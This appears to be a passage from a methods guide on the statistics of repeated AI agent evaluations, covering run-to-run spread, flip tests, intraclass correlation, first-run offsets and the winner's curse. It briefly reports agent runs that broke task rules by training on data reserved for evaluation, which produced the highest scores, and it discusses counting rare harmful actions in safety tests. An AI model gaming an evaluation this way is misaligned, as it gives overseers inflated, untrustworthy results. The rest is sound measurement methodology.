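The formula also treats the spread as known. If the 1.5 comes from ten runs of a single agent, the true spread could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.7, and the number of runs required for a 2-point gain anywhere from 5 to 30. The smallest entries in the table are too low for a team that has no earlier measurement of the spread. With two runs per agent, a team that estimates the spread from those four runs needs a difference of 4.30 standard errors instead of 1.96.

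In their flight-delay experiment, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each. They then compared every possible set of three runs from one combination with every set of three from another that used the same model. With only three runs each, the combination with the lower overall average scored higher in 28 to 44 percent of comparisons. By a rounded version of the same formula, telling two agents apart on the same model would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. They note that they chose these gaps between agents after seeing the data, and advise planning a comparison around the smallest difference that would change a decision.

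### The spread to expect from independent tasks

Engineers can also predict the spread from the results of individual tasks. A task that the agent solves with probability *p* adds either 1 or 0 to the total, with a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). If the *N* tasks succeed or fail independently, their variances add up, and the expected spread is

√[Σ*p*(1 − *p*)] / *N*

For the bug-fixing agent, only the 12 uncertain tasks contribute variance, 0.25 each. The sum is 3, and √3/40 again gives a standard deviation of 4.3 points.

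The usual error bar, or binomial error, is √(0.65 × 0.35/40), or 7.5 points. It is larger than the true spread because it uses the average success rate of 0.65 for every task. The average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the tasks equals the binomial variance minus the variance in success rate between tasks, here 0.2275 − 0.1525 = 0.075. The more the tasks differ in difficulty, the further the true spread falls below the binomial error. A task that always passes or always fails adds nothing to the spread.

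The data from Bjarnason and colleagues fit this. All 12 measured spreads are below the binomial error of 1.7 to 2.2 points. Two configurations allow a closer check. In five attempts per task, DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solves 52.9 percent of the tasks at least once and 15.5 percent every time, so 37.4 percent have mixed results. For a task solved with probability *p*, the chance of a mixed result in five attempts is 5*x*(1 − *x*), where *x* = *p*(1 − *p*). Since *x* can't exceed 0.25, its average over the tasks must lie between 0.075 and 0.100. The expected spread is then 1.2 to 1.4 points, close to the measured 1.5 and well below the binomial 2.1. The same calculation for Devstral-2 in nano-agent gives 1.0 to 1.2 points, and the measured spread was 1.1.

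Engineers have to estimate each *p* from a small number of attempts, *m*, which makes *p*(1 − *p*) too small on average. Multiplying by *m*/(*m* − 1) corrects this. In the five runs of *AgentLens*, 16 of the 32 scenarios were unstable. Seven of these passed either once or four times, and each contributes 0.2 after the correction. The other nine passed two or three times and contribute 0.3 each. The sum is 4.1, so the expected spread of the pass rate is √4.1/32, or 6.3 points. The benchmark's headline quality index can hide this variation. Its standard deviation over the same runs was only 0.94 points, because it averages the pass rate with five scores from a language-model judge.

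Results for individual tasks estimate the variance much more precisely than the totals do. Wang simulated five runs of 100 tasks, each with a success rate of one half. The variance calculated from the five totals was typically off by about 70 percent of the true value, while the variance calculated task by task was typically off by about 3 percent. The advantage is smaller when few tasks have uncertain outcomes. For the bug-fixing agent, the task-by-task estimate would be off by about 9 percent.

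Two runs can be enough for a useful estimate. A flip is a task that passes in one run and fails in the other. The expected number of flips is 2Σ*p*(1 − *p*), so half the observed number estimates the sum in the formula. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, gave 294 questions to 14 models twice, without an agent harness and with the same settings at temperature 0. Gemini 3.7 Flash had no flips, while DeepSeek V4 Flash had 32, which gives an expected spread of √16/294, or 1.4 points.

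The standard deviation of the run totals captures shared causes such as an overloaded server, but the task-by-task estimate does not, so the engineers should compare the two. If the tasks are independent, the standard deviation of the totals has only about a one in 20 chance of exceeding the estimate by more than 37 percent with ten runs, or by more than 54 percent with five. A larger excess suggests that something shifted whole runs, or at least large groups of tasks.

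*cua-speedrun* (2026), which tests how quickly agents operate a desktop computer, provides a small example. GPT-6 Astra attempted the same 50 tasks five times. It earned full credit for 42 tasks in every run, for 2 tasks in four of the five runs, and for the remaining 6 in none. The standard deviation of the score was 1.79 points, which is the value expected if the two occasional failures happened in the same run and each lost a full task's credit. If they had happened in separate runs, it would have been 1.10. The failures may have had a shared cause, such as a slow machine, but two unrelated failures would also fall in the same run one time in five.

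### Seven identical runs and the flip test

*Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (Galeone, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports seven runs of an agent that answers research questions from company filings. Each run used the same 18 questions, with 149 grading criteria in total. The agent met 119, 116, 120, 123, 105, 116 and 109 criteria, an average of 115.4 with a standard deviation of 6.3, or 4.3 percentage points. On nine other questions with 90 criteria, three runs met 54, 56 and 61, a standard deviation of 4.0 points. The judge caused little of this movement. Across the seven runs, its three votes on each criterion disagreed in only 12 of 1,043 cases.

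The score fell from 123 in run 4 to 105 in run 5. The flip test checks whether such a fall is larger than chance would produce. If nothing has changed, a criterion that flips is as likely to go from fail to pass as from pass to fail, so the flips should divide roughly evenly. Galeone and colleagues counted 28 flips between these runs, and the net fall was 18, so 23 criteria must have flipped from pass to fail and 5 the other way. In 28 tosses of a fair coin, the probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is 0.0009.

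The number of flips is available for five pairs of consecutive runs, and the same calculation works for each:

| Runs | Criteria met | Flips down | Flips up | *p* if flips are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 119, 116 | 11 | 8 | 0.65 |
| 3 and 4 | 120, 123 | 9 | 12 | 0.66 |
| 4 and 5 | 123, 105 | 23 | 5 | 0.0009 |
| 5 and 6 | 105, 116 | 2 | 13 | 0.007 |
| 6 and 7 | 116, 109 | 13 | 6 | 0.17 |

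Two of the five comparisons give a *p*-value below 0.01, although nobody had changed the agent. In Lee's data, by contrast, the 14 models had 221 flips, 115 down and 106 up, which is about as even a split as independent flips would give (*p* = 0.59).

The likely explanation is that the finance agent's criteria are not independent. Each question has about eight, and the judge applies them all to a single final answer. Galeone and colleagues found that the agent sometimes opened the filing for the wrong financial period. It did so for Amazon in six of the seven runs, and for three other companies in some runs but not others. A mistake like that can make an answer fail several criteria at once. The 23 downward flips might come from three bad answers, and the 5 upward flips from one good one. If so, the comparison is between three worse answers and one better one, which is no evidence of a change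 (*p* = 0.63).

The spread of the totals supports this explanation. The five pairs average 20.4 flips, so independent criteria would give a spread of √10.2, or 3.2 criteria. The measured spread is twice that, which makes the variance four times as large. If all the criteria of a question always passed or failed together, the variance would be about eight times that of independent criteria, so partial dependence within questions is enough to explain the excess. These totals cannot rule out an additional shift that affected whole runs.

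The fall of 18 from run 4, the highest score, to run 5, the lowest, is not unusual for runs with a spread of 6.3. Seven such runs have an average gap of 17 between the highest and lowest scores. If every order of the runs is equally likely, the lowest comes directly after the highest one time in seven.

Dependence within questions can also hide a real change. Suppose a stricter grader costs the agent one criterion on each of nine questions, while a lucky search gains it nine criteria on a tenth. In the naive test, the nine flips down and nine flips up cancel out, so the result is no change. If the engineers compare whole questions, nine got worse and one got better, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance with a probability of only about 0.02. When several criteria depend on the same answer, the engineers should test the change in each question's total. For tasks that run one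 after another in the same project, the right unit is the project.

### Intraclass correlation

Mustahsan and colleagues recommend a measure from psychology and medicine, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It is the share of the variance in individual results that comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = *B* / (*B* + *W*)

As before, *B* is the variance in success rate between tasks and *W* is the average variance between attempts at the same task. The ICC is 1 if every task always passes or always fails, and 0 if all tasks have the same success rate, so that which ones pass is due only to chance. The bug-fixing agent has an ICC of 0.1525/0.2275, or 0.67. If tasks succeed or fail independently, the expected spread of scores between runs is the binomial error multiplied by √(1 − ICC), here 7.5 × 0.57 = 4.3 points.

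They measured the ICC with 64 attempts per question on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools. The last column is calculated from their results with the formula above.

| GAIA level | Model with web search | Accuracy | ICC | Expected spread of one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (53 questions) | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 3.8 points |
| 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 3.2 points |
| 2 (86 questions) | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 2.6 points |
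| 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 2.7 points |
| 3 (26 questions) | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 4.1 points |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 5.9 points |

A low intraclass correlation (ICC) doesn't imply that an agent's score moves a lot between runs, so a noise band has to be calculated from the spread itself. Mustahsan and colleagues describe single runs of GPT-4o on level 3 as essentially unreliable, because 70 percent of the variance came from inconsistency between attempts. But GPT-5 has twice the ICC on the same questions and a larger spread. GPT-4o fails most of these questions nearly every time, so its results vary little either between questions or between attempts.

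On 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents, the ICC ranged from 0.496 to 0.735 across eight models. GPT-5 with web search was the most accurate model and had the lowest ICC. Mustahsan and colleagues advise trusting an accuracy gain only if the ICC also improves. Anyone following that rule would distrust GPT-5's 14-point lead over GPT-4o with web search, but with 64 attempts per question, the lead is far too large to be luck on these questions. The rule makes more sense for a team choosing a component that has to behave predictably inside a larger system.

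Estimates of the ICC from few attempts tend to be too high. For GPT-5 on level 3, the estimate fell from 0.686 with two attempts per question to 0.629 with 64. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend at least 32 attempts for complex reasoning. Much of the bias comes from their formula, which calculates *B* from each question's average score without removing the random error left in that average. Subtracting *W* divided by the number of attempts from *B*, as Zeng and colleagues do in a similar calculation, gives an ICC of 0.63 with either two or 64 attempts.

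The ICC can be much lower for other kinds of agent. *EVA-Bench* (2026), which tests voice agents on 213 scenarios, reports ICCs of 0.27 to 0.31 for task completion. At an ICC of 0.3, the spread is 84 percent of the binomial error, so the binomial formula overstates the spread only slightly.

### Rare behaviours in safety tests

Safety tests often count rare events. Suppose an agent takes a harmful action in 3 percent of attempts, and the test has 200 scenarios. If every scenario carries the same 3 percent risk, the standard deviation of the measured rate is √(0.03 × 0.97/200), or 1.2 percentage points, which is 40 percent of the rate itself. The expected number of incidents is 6, and about 97 percent of runs will have between 2 and 11. Two runs of an unchanged agent could easily produce rates of 1.5 and 4.5 percent, and a reader might conclude that the agent had become three times as dangerous.

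If the scenarios are independent, the spread is at most 1.2 points. If the same six scenarios trigger the behaviour every time and the others never do, the rate is still 3 percent but the spread is zero. Repeating the test and recording which scenarios fail shows whether a few scenarios trigger the behaviour reliably or all of them carry a small risk.

Small changes in a rare behaviour take many runs to detect. By the same reasoning, detecting a rise from 3 to 6 percent takes about 4 runs of each agent, while detecting a rise from 3 to 4 percent takes about 27, or 5,400 scenarios per agent. Even a run of 200 scenarios with no incidents is compatible at the 95 percent level with a true rate of up to 1.5 percent.

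Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that in 10 of their 312 runs, the delivered program broke the task's data rules, for example by training on data reserved for evaluation. One of the six combinations of agent and model did this in 5 of its 52 runs, and two never did. This is weak evidence that the combinations differ, because if all six had been equally likely to break the rules, one of them would still have had at least five of the ten violations about 9 percent of the time.

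The ten runs also included the seven highest scores in the experiment. Removing them lowered the median run-to-run standard deviation from 0.0133 to 0.0107 and the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695. A few rule-breaking runs can therefore inflate the measured spread, so evaluators should check for such runs before calculating it and report how often they occur.

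## Testing whether the first run differs from the later ones

Engineers look closely at the first run because it often becomes the baseline. When its score differs from the later scores, they have to compare that difference with the differences an unchanged agent produces by chance.

### The rank of the first run

If *k* runs are exchangeable, the first has a 1/*k* chance of scoring highest and the same chance of scoring lowest, so the chance of one or the other is 2/*k*. With seven runs, that is 29 percent. A first run that scores higher than all six later ones is therefore weak evidence of an offset.

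Kuchibhotla (2020), in *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests*, shows that a value's rank divided by the number of values is a valid *p*-value when the values are exchangeable. With *k* runs, the smallest possible *p*-value is therefore 1/*k*. To reach the one-sided 5 percent level, the engineers need at least 20 runs, and the first run's score must be the most extreme in the direction they predicted. If they test for an offset in either direction, they need at least 40 runs.

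The rank argument works for scores with any distribution, and the scores don't have to be independent, only exchangeable. For example, if a faulty machine lowers every score by the same unknown amount, the shared fault makes the scores dependent, but they are still exchangeable. If someone repairs the machine after the first run, the scores are no longer exchangeable.

Testing whether the first run scored lower than the others requires a rule for ties. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of a coding agent on 300 software bugs, with scores of 17.33, 18.00, 18.00, 18.67, 17.33 and 18.33 percent. The first and fifth runs tie for the lowest score. Kuchibhotla breaks ties by adding a tiny random number to each score, which would rank the first run lowest half the time. A more cautious rule treats the tied run as if it had scored below the first. Two of the six runs scored 17.33 or less, so the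 one-sided *p*-value is 2/6, or 0.33.

### A test for one agent

Ranks ignore distance. In the invented series with a first-run offset, the first run scored 77.5 and the best of the seven later runs scored 70, but the one-sided rank *p*-value is still only 1/8. A *t*-test also uses the size of the gap:

*t* = (*y*₁ − *ȳ*) / (*s*√(1 + 1/(*k* − 1)))

Here *y*₁ is the first score, and *ȳ* and *s* are the average and standard deviation of the *k* − 1 later scores. The 1 under the square root accounts for the random error of the first run, and the 1/(*k* − 1) accounts for the error in the later average. If all *k* scores are independent draws from the same normal distribution, *t* follows a *t*-distribution with *k* − 2 degrees of freedom. Its tails are heavier than those of the normal distribution because *s* is only an estimate.

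Neuropsychologists often use the formula to compare one patient with a small group of healthy people. In *The R package singcar*, Rittmo and McIntosh trace it to a 1981 biology text by Sokal and Rohlf.

The later runs in the invented series average 65, with a standard deviation of 3.5, so *t* is 12.5/3.8, or 3.3. With 6 degrees of freedom, *p* is 0.016, which is fairly strong evidence of an offset.

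The seven runs of the finance agent in the previous section met 119, 116, 120, 123, 105, 116 and 109 of 149 criteria. The later six average 114.8, with a standard deviation of 6.7. The first run is 4.2 criteria above that average. Dividing this difference by 6.7 × √(7/6) = 7.3 gives *t* = 0.57 (*p* = 0.59), so this first run is not unusual. On the nine other questions that Galeone and colleagues used, the first of three runs met the fewest criteria, so its difference from the later runs has the opposite sign.

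The same calculation gives a prediction interval, the range in which a first run should fall if it is like the others:

*ȳ* ± *t*\* × *s*√(1 + 1/(*k* − 1))

The multiplier *t*\* is 2.57 for a 95 percent interval with 5 degrees of freedom. For the finance agent, the interval is 96 to 134 criteria. Crawford and Garthwaite (2012), in *Single case research in neuropsychology*, confirm that the *t*-test and the prediction interval are equivalent as significance tests and keep false positives at the intended rate.

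Two shortcuts give too many false alarms. One is to divide the gap by *s*, as if *s* were the true spread, and call the result significant above 1.96. With seven runs, the false-alarm rate is then 13 percent instead of 5. The other is to treat the first score as an exact number and test whether the later average differs from it, which means dividing the gap by *s*/√(*k* − 1). This raises the false-alarm rate to 38 percent. Crawford and Garthwaite found that three *t*-tests used in neuropsychology performed even worse than the first shortcut.

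In *Accelerate Bench*, the agent Hy3 scored 11.16 on its first run, then 12.05 and 12.17. The first shortcut is badly misleading here. It puts the first score 11 standard deviations below the average of the other two, but only because those two happened to be close together. The correct test gives *t* = −9.1 with one degree of freedom, and *p* is 0.07.

The engineers should also plot the scores in order before they test the first one, because the formula assumes that the later runs are exchangeable. In the invented drifting series, the first run ties for the highest score, but the steady decline inflates *s*, so *t* is only 1.4.

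### A run chosen because it looks odd

In the finance agent's series, run 5 looks more unusual than run 1. It met 105 criteria, while the other six runs averaged 117.2 with a standard deviation of 4.8. The same formula gives *t* = −2.35 and *p* = 0.066, close to the usual 0.05 threshold.

That *p*-value would be right if someone had decided to test run 5 before seeing any scores. Choosing run 5 because it scored lowest amounts to comparing all seven runs and keeping the most extreme, and the most extreme of seven ordinary runs will usually have a small *p*-value. A simple correction multiplies the *p*-value by the number of runs that could have been chosen, which gives at most 7 × 0.066 = 0.46.

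NIST's *Grubbs' Test for Outliers* includes the same correction in its threshold. The test divides the largest distance from the overall average by the standard deviation of all the runs. For run 5 this ratio is 10.4/6.3, or 1.64, which is below the threshold of 2.02 for seven runs. This is equivalent to raising the *t*-test's threshold from 2.57 to about 4.4. NIST also warns against deleting an outlier without reason to believe it is an error.

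Engineers who planned from the start to test the first run don't need to correct for multiple comparisons, but they do if they chose it because its score looked odd and would have been just as interested in an odd last run. Testing several agents also involves multiple comparisons. If a team separately tests the first runs of eight independent agents, at least one result will fall below *p* = 0.05 by chance about a third of the time.

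### A test for several agents

An agent has only one first run, and adding later runs does not reduce the random error in that first score. Even with unlimited later runs, an offset has to be about 2.8 times the run-to-run spread to have an 80 percent chance of being detected. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a median spread of 1.5 points, so the offset would have to be about 4.2 points.

The engineers can test for a first-run offset using all the agents evaluated in the same rounds. For each agent, they subtract the average of the later runs from the first run. They then average these differences across agents and divide by the standard error of that average. If the offset affects all agents equally and the spread between an agent's runs is 1.5 points, running eight agents three times each gives an 80 percent chance of detecting an offset of about 2.1 points. If all 24 runs were of one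 agent, the offset would have to be about 4.5 points to have the same chance of being detected.

The three rounds of *Accelerate Bench* provide a real case. The differences below come from its published scores.

| Agent's model | Round 1 | Average of rounds 2 and 3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4-Preview | 34.61 | 36.46 | −1.85 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27.87 | 30.67 | −2.80 |
| Grok 4.6 | 27.53 | 25.48 | +2.05 |
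| GLM-5.3-Flash | 25.42 | 25.66 | −0.24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19.23 | 21.46 | −2.23 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.47 | 20.74 | −1.27 |
| GLM-5.2 | 19.29 | 17.07 | +2.22 |
| Hy3 | 11.16 | 12.11 | −0.95 |
| Mean | 23.07 | 23.71 | −0.63 |

The differences have a standard deviation of 1.88, so the standard error is 1.88/√8 = 0.66 and *t* is −0.95. With 7 degrees of freedom, *p* is 0.37. Six of the eight agents did worse in the first round than in the later ones, but eight fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly 29 percent of the time. The third round looked more unusual in the original table, but comparing it with the first two gives a *t* of only 1.26, even before correcting for having chosen it for that reason.

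Ranks also become more useful with several agents. If the three rounds are exchangeable, each agent has a one-in-three chance of scoring lowest in the first. The probability that all eight agents do so is (1/3)⁸, or about 0.00015, provided the agents vary independently. In *Accelerate Bench*, four of the eight scored lowest in the first round, and four or more would do so by chance 26 percent of the time.

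### How *Accelerate Bench* orders its rounds

This calculation assumes that round 1 started first. But the benchmark's developers sorted the attempts by when they finished, which may not match the order in which they started.

Sorting attempts by completion time can create an offset between rounds even when all the attempts ran under the same conditions. Suppose an agent stops early on half of its attempts and scores 20 points on them, while the other half take longer and score 40. The engineers start three attempts at every task simultaneously and assign them to rounds in the order they finish. For each task, round 1 gets a short attempt whenever at least one of the three is short, which happens seven times in eight. The expected scores are therefore 22.5 for the first round, 30 for the second and 37.5 for the third. If shorter attempts tend to score higher, the first round will have the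 highest expected score instead.

Round 1 does not always contain an agent's true first attempt at a task, because the developers kept only the three most recent eligible attempts for each agent and task. In 49 of the 256 combinations, they left out at least one older eligible attempt. They also replaced attempts that were interrupted when a model service or machine failed. Some replacements continued the interrupted session with a new eight-hour limit, so a later round could include attempts with more total working time. That advantage was probably small, since only 10 of 91 continued attempts in an earlier set of data took more than eight hours in total.

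The selection rule does not use scores, so the developers could not have favoured good results. But the small difference between the rounds is only weak evidence about true first runs, because the sorting could have hidden a real offset or created a false one. To test for a first-run offset, engineers should number the runs by start time, decide the order in advance and keep the number of every run they replace.

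### Agents that share a day

When eight agents make their first runs on the same Monday, that day's effect *r* is common to all their scores, so the runs are not eight independent pieces of evidence about first runs. Averaging over more agents shrinks the random errors but leaves *r* the same size.

Suppose each day shifts all scores by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 points, and each agent has a spread of 1.5 points. Eight agents make one run on each of three days. The first day's shift is as random as the others, but the test for several agents will find a significant first-run offset 56 percent of the time. The test correctly detects that the first day differed from the other two, but the team can't conclude that first runs generally differ from later ones, because it has observed only one first day.

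Biologists call this error pseudoreplication. Unlike genuine replication, it inflates the sample size and makes the evidence look stronger than it is (*What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*). Jordan (2018), in *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication*, adds that an analysis has to account for any correlation between the measurements.

The model provider can cause a change in scores that several agents share. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest, but did not test, that providers may send requests to compressed versions of a model when traffic is heavy. This would lower the scores of every agent using that model at the time.

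An offset in all agents, including those with models from different companies, suggests a change in something they share, such as the grader or the machines. If only agents that use one company's models show it, that company's service is a more likely source. An offset in a single agent suggests an effect specific to that agent, or chance. To test a single agent, the engineers can reuse the formula for one run, replacing the scores with the agents' differences. GLM-5.2 has the largest positive difference in the table, +2.22, while the other seven average −1.04 with a standard deviation of 1.60. This gives *t* = 1.9 and *p* = 0.11, before correcting for having picked the agent that stood out.

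Comparing results task by task does not remove differences caused by running the agents on different days. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) compares an agent that works from three English documents with versions in which one or all three are in another language. The versions with one translated document ran together, but the English baseline and the fully translated version had run at least a day earlier. The researchers paired the results by task and repetition, but acknowledge that pairing cannot rule out a change at the provider between the two periods. They say that repeating all the runs within one period, in reverse order, would settle the question, but they did not do this.

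With several agents, staggered starts can separate the effect of a first run from the effect of the day it was made. Half of the agents make their first run on Monday and the other half on Tuesday. If first runs are unusual, the offset appears on Monday in one half and on Tuesday in the other, whereas if Monday was unusual, it appears only in the agents that ran that day.

### What a non-significant result allows

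A non-significant test means that the scores are compatible with no offset, but they may be just as compatible with a large one. The engineers should therefore report an interval for the offset, which is the measured difference plus or minus the same margin as in the prediction interval.

The finance agent's first run scored 2.8 percentage points above the average of its later runs, with a 95 percent interval for the offset of −9.8 to +15.3 points. The difference is not statistically significant, but the true offset could still be larger than most improvements a team would hope to measure.

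With two or three runs, the width of the interval depends almost entirely on whether the engineers already know the spread. The table gives the margin on either side of the measured difference when the spread is 1.5 points.

| Total runs | Spread estimated from the later runs | Spread known in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | No estimate possible | ±4.2 points |
| 3 | ±23.3 | ±3.6 |
| 4 | ±7.5 | ±3.4 |
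| 5 | ±5.3 | ±3.3 |
| 7 | ±4.2 | ±3.2 |
| 10 | ±3.6 | ±3.1 |
| 20 | ±3.2 | ±3.0 |

If a team has only two runs, with scores of 50 and 49, and knows the spread is 1.5 points, the offset could be anything from −3.2 to +5.2 points. A third run barely narrows this range. For the bug-fixing agent, whose spread is 4.3 points, the margin is 12 points either way with two runs and more than 10 with three.

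GPT-6 Astra's three runs on a newer version of *Accelerate Bench* scored 50.87, 48.49 and 46.04 when the developers measured them against a baseline with tuned build settings. The scores fell with each run, but if run order had no effect, three runs would still come out in this order one time in six. Estimating the spread from only the second and third runs gives an interval of −23 to +31 points for the first-run offset.

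*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), which tests small coding agents, gives better information about the spread. Its unchanged baseline agent attempted each of 128 tasks four times in one session and four more times in another. It succeeded in 103 of 512 attempts in the first session and 97 of 512 in the second, a difference of 1.17 points. Based on the results of individual tasks, the expected standard deviation of the difference between two sessions is 1.44 points. The measured difference shows no sign of an offset, but the interval runs from −1.7 to +4.0 points. An offset of 4 points would be a fifth of the agent's score, since it succeeds in only about 20 percent of attempts.

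Engineers can claim that the first run has no important offset only if the whole interval for the offset lies within limits they set beforehand. For the eight agents in *Accelerate Bench*, the 95 percent interval for a shared first-round offset is −2.2 to +0.9 points. This would rule out a shared offset of 3 points if the rounds were in their true order and the agents varied independently. But the eight differences are closer together than the gaps between rounds 2 and 3 would suggest. A standard error based on those gaps widens the interval to −3.7 to +2.5 points, which no longer rules out an offset of −3 points.

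Engineers with only one agent can get more first runs by repeating the whole session from a fresh setup. Each session gives one difference between its first run and its later ones. With a known spread of 1.5 points and three runs per session, five sessions reduce the margin of error from 3.6 points to 1.6. Fifteen runs in a single session would leave it at about 3.0, because only one of them would be a first run.

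## Finding the cause of a first-run offset, and reporting one that stays unexplained

When a first run differs from later ones by more than the run-to-run spread explains, engineers look for what was different about that run. Sometimes the only difference is that someone used its score to make a decision, while the agent and the instrument stayed the same throughout.

### A first score that decided what to keep

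Suppose the engineers write four new prompts for the bug-fixing agent, run each version once and keep the one with the highest score. The prompts are equally good, so every version has an expected score of 65, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. The highest of four scores averages 1.03 standard deviations above the expected score, so the version they keep scores about 69.4 on its first run. Its expected score on the second run is still 65. The fall of 4.4 points looks like a first-run offset, but nothing changed between the two runs.

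Statisticians call the excess in the first score the winner's curse, and they call the return towards the ordinary level regression to the mean. The tests in the previous section don't allow for this excess. If the engineers know the level and the spread, an ordinary first run has a 2.5 percent chance of looking significantly high, and the best of four first runs has a 9.6 percent chance.

If the versions really differ, the winner keeps part of its lead. With normal distributions, the share it keeps on average is

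*s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the versions' true levels and *e* is the standard deviation of the random error in one score. With *s* = 3 and *e* = 4.3, the share is 0.33. A version that led the average of all the versions by 6 points should lead by about 2 when the engineers run them all again.

The bias grows when most changes do harm. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, work out the case of a single change that lowers the true score by *e*, where *e* is now the standard deviation of the error in the measured gain. The gain looks positive only if the error exceeds *e*, which happens 16 percent of the time. In those cases the error averages

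*e* × φ(1) / (1 − Φ(1)) ≈ 1.53*e*

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative probability. An accepted change therefore shows an average gain of 0.53*e* although it costs *e*. For the bug-fixing agent with one run per version, *e* is 4.3 × √2, or 6.1 points. A change that costs 6.1 points and passes this test will appear to gain 3.2.

Hu and Tang compared their formula's predictions with experiments in which Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions for short tasks, such as classifying questions. In each round, the language model wrote four new versions, and the system kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. When a change was accepted in the first round on 16 test items, its gain on those items was on average 9.1 points larger than its gain on 600 separate items, close to the predicted 9.0. The predictions for individual settings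 were off by several points, so the formula describes averages better than single cases.

Most of the error in these experiments came from the choice of items. A rerun on the same 16 items would have reproduced much of the inflated score, and only new items could show that it was inflated. When an agent is evaluated twice on the same tasks, only the part of its score that varies randomly between runs regresses to the mean.

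### Scores that fell, and scores that rose

*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (Tian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports both measurements for real agents. A language model repeatedly proposed edits to the harness of a travel-planning agent, two at a time. The researchers ran each edited agent four times on 48 tasks, kept the better edit if it passed their rules, then measured the resulting agent again with four new runs. Scores can range from 0 to 1.

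| Agent's model | Round | Score when judged | Score measured afresh | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8 | 0.316 | 0.282 | −0.034 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 10 | 0.327 | 0.288 | −0.039 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 11 | 0.323 | 0.305 | −0.018 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1 | 0.380 | 0.377 | −0.003 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 | 0.379 | 0.366 | −0.013 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3 | 0.374 | 0.390 | +0.016 |

The smaller model's scores fell by 0.030 on average, and the larger model's did not fall. Choosing between two edits explains only a little of the smaller model's fall. The typical spread of one run was 0.023, so an average of four runs has a standard error of 0.0115, and the better of two equally good edits would score only about 0.006 too high. Tian and colleagues give the smaller model's figures for three of its ten accepted rounds. If those were the three largest falls, random error would bring the expected average fall to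 about 0.024, close to the reported 0.030. Time may also have contributed, since an unchanged model's score moved by up to 0.035 within seven hours on one machine.

Selection can't explain a score that rises. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, trained small game-playing agents with 240 different reward formulas. Half of the formulas came from random search and half from CMA-ES, a method that adapts its proposals to earlier results. Each formula's score came from three training runs on each of two tasks. Metoyer then retrained the agents for the top three formulas from each method ten times per task, with fresh random seeds:

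| Search method | Scores in the search | Scores on re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.707, 0.692, 0.676 | 0.587, 0.596, 0.497 |
| Random search | 0.610, 0.584, 0.510 | 0.632, 0.626, 0.619 |

All six formulas were the best of 120, so their scores should have fallen because of the winner's curse. The scores of the random-search formulas rose instead, by 0.022 to 0.108. Metoyer names a difference in seeds as another possible explanation but did not test it. Formulas in the same batch shared a set of seeds, and the re-evaluation used other seeds, which may have been easier or harder. In the score equation, a shift that a set of seeds causes in every score in a batch is a shared effect *r*.

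Rerunning some ordinary formulas with the new seeds would have helped separate the two explanations. When engineers rerun every version they tried, including rejected ones, regression to the mean lowers the high scores and raises the low ones but leaves the expected average of all versions unchanged. If the average moves by more than random error can explain, something other than selection caused the shift.

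### Measuring the baseline again

A lucky score does more harm when it becomes the baseline. In an earlier experiment by Tian and colleagues, the baseline for the Qwen3.5-9B agent came from one unusually high score, and the system then rejected eight edits in a row, although all of their scores were within noise of that baseline. The researchers then made it a rule to re-measure every accepted agent before judging the next edit.

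A low baseline has the opposite effect. In *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined programs that rewrite an agent's written instructions, called a skill, and keep a rewrite if the agent then solves more development tasks, out of at most 30. They ran two of these programs, SkillOpt and GEPA, on three benchmarks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In all six experiments, the baseline was the lowest of the original skill's two or three development scores. The original skill solved 1 to 5 more tasks in its other runs than in the baseline run, and the programs' reported gains were also 1 to 5 tasks.

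To measure the gain from selection alone, Zhou and colleagues simulated the same procedure with candidates identical to the original skill. These candidates reached the reported gains with a probability of 0.56 to 0.94. With a randomly drawn baseline, the probability of reaching the gains of 4 and 5 tasks on a customer-service benchmark fell to between 0.02 and 0.17, so the low baseline accounted for much of the apparent progress there. On separate test tasks, the 16 skills that the researchers obtained from three such programs and two models averaged only 0.1 points above the original.

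They also simulated stricter rules for accepting a rewrite. A program that compares one run of each skill accepts an unchanged candidate 24 to 41 percent of the time, depending on the benchmark. If the candidate has to win again in a second run, the figure drops to between 6 and 17 percent, and the program still accepts 55 to 94 percent of rewrites that truly solve two more tasks. Accepting any higher total over three runs per skill does not help, because totals tie less often than single-run scores and the program accepts 34 to 45 percent of unchanged candidates.

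A new baseline also has random error. Zhou and colleagues later tested six rewritten skills on the customer-service benchmark with an updated release of the DeepSeek model. They reran the original skill once on that release, and it scored 5.8 points below its earlier average. The six rewritten skills ranged from 4.4 points below that earlier average to 0.9 points above it, but all six beat the new baseline, by 1.3 to 6.7 points. The new baseline is the fairer comparison because it uses the same release, but it is a single run. If that run happened to score low, all six gains are too large by the same amount. Several new baseline runs, interleaved with runs of the rewritten skills, would reduce this risk.

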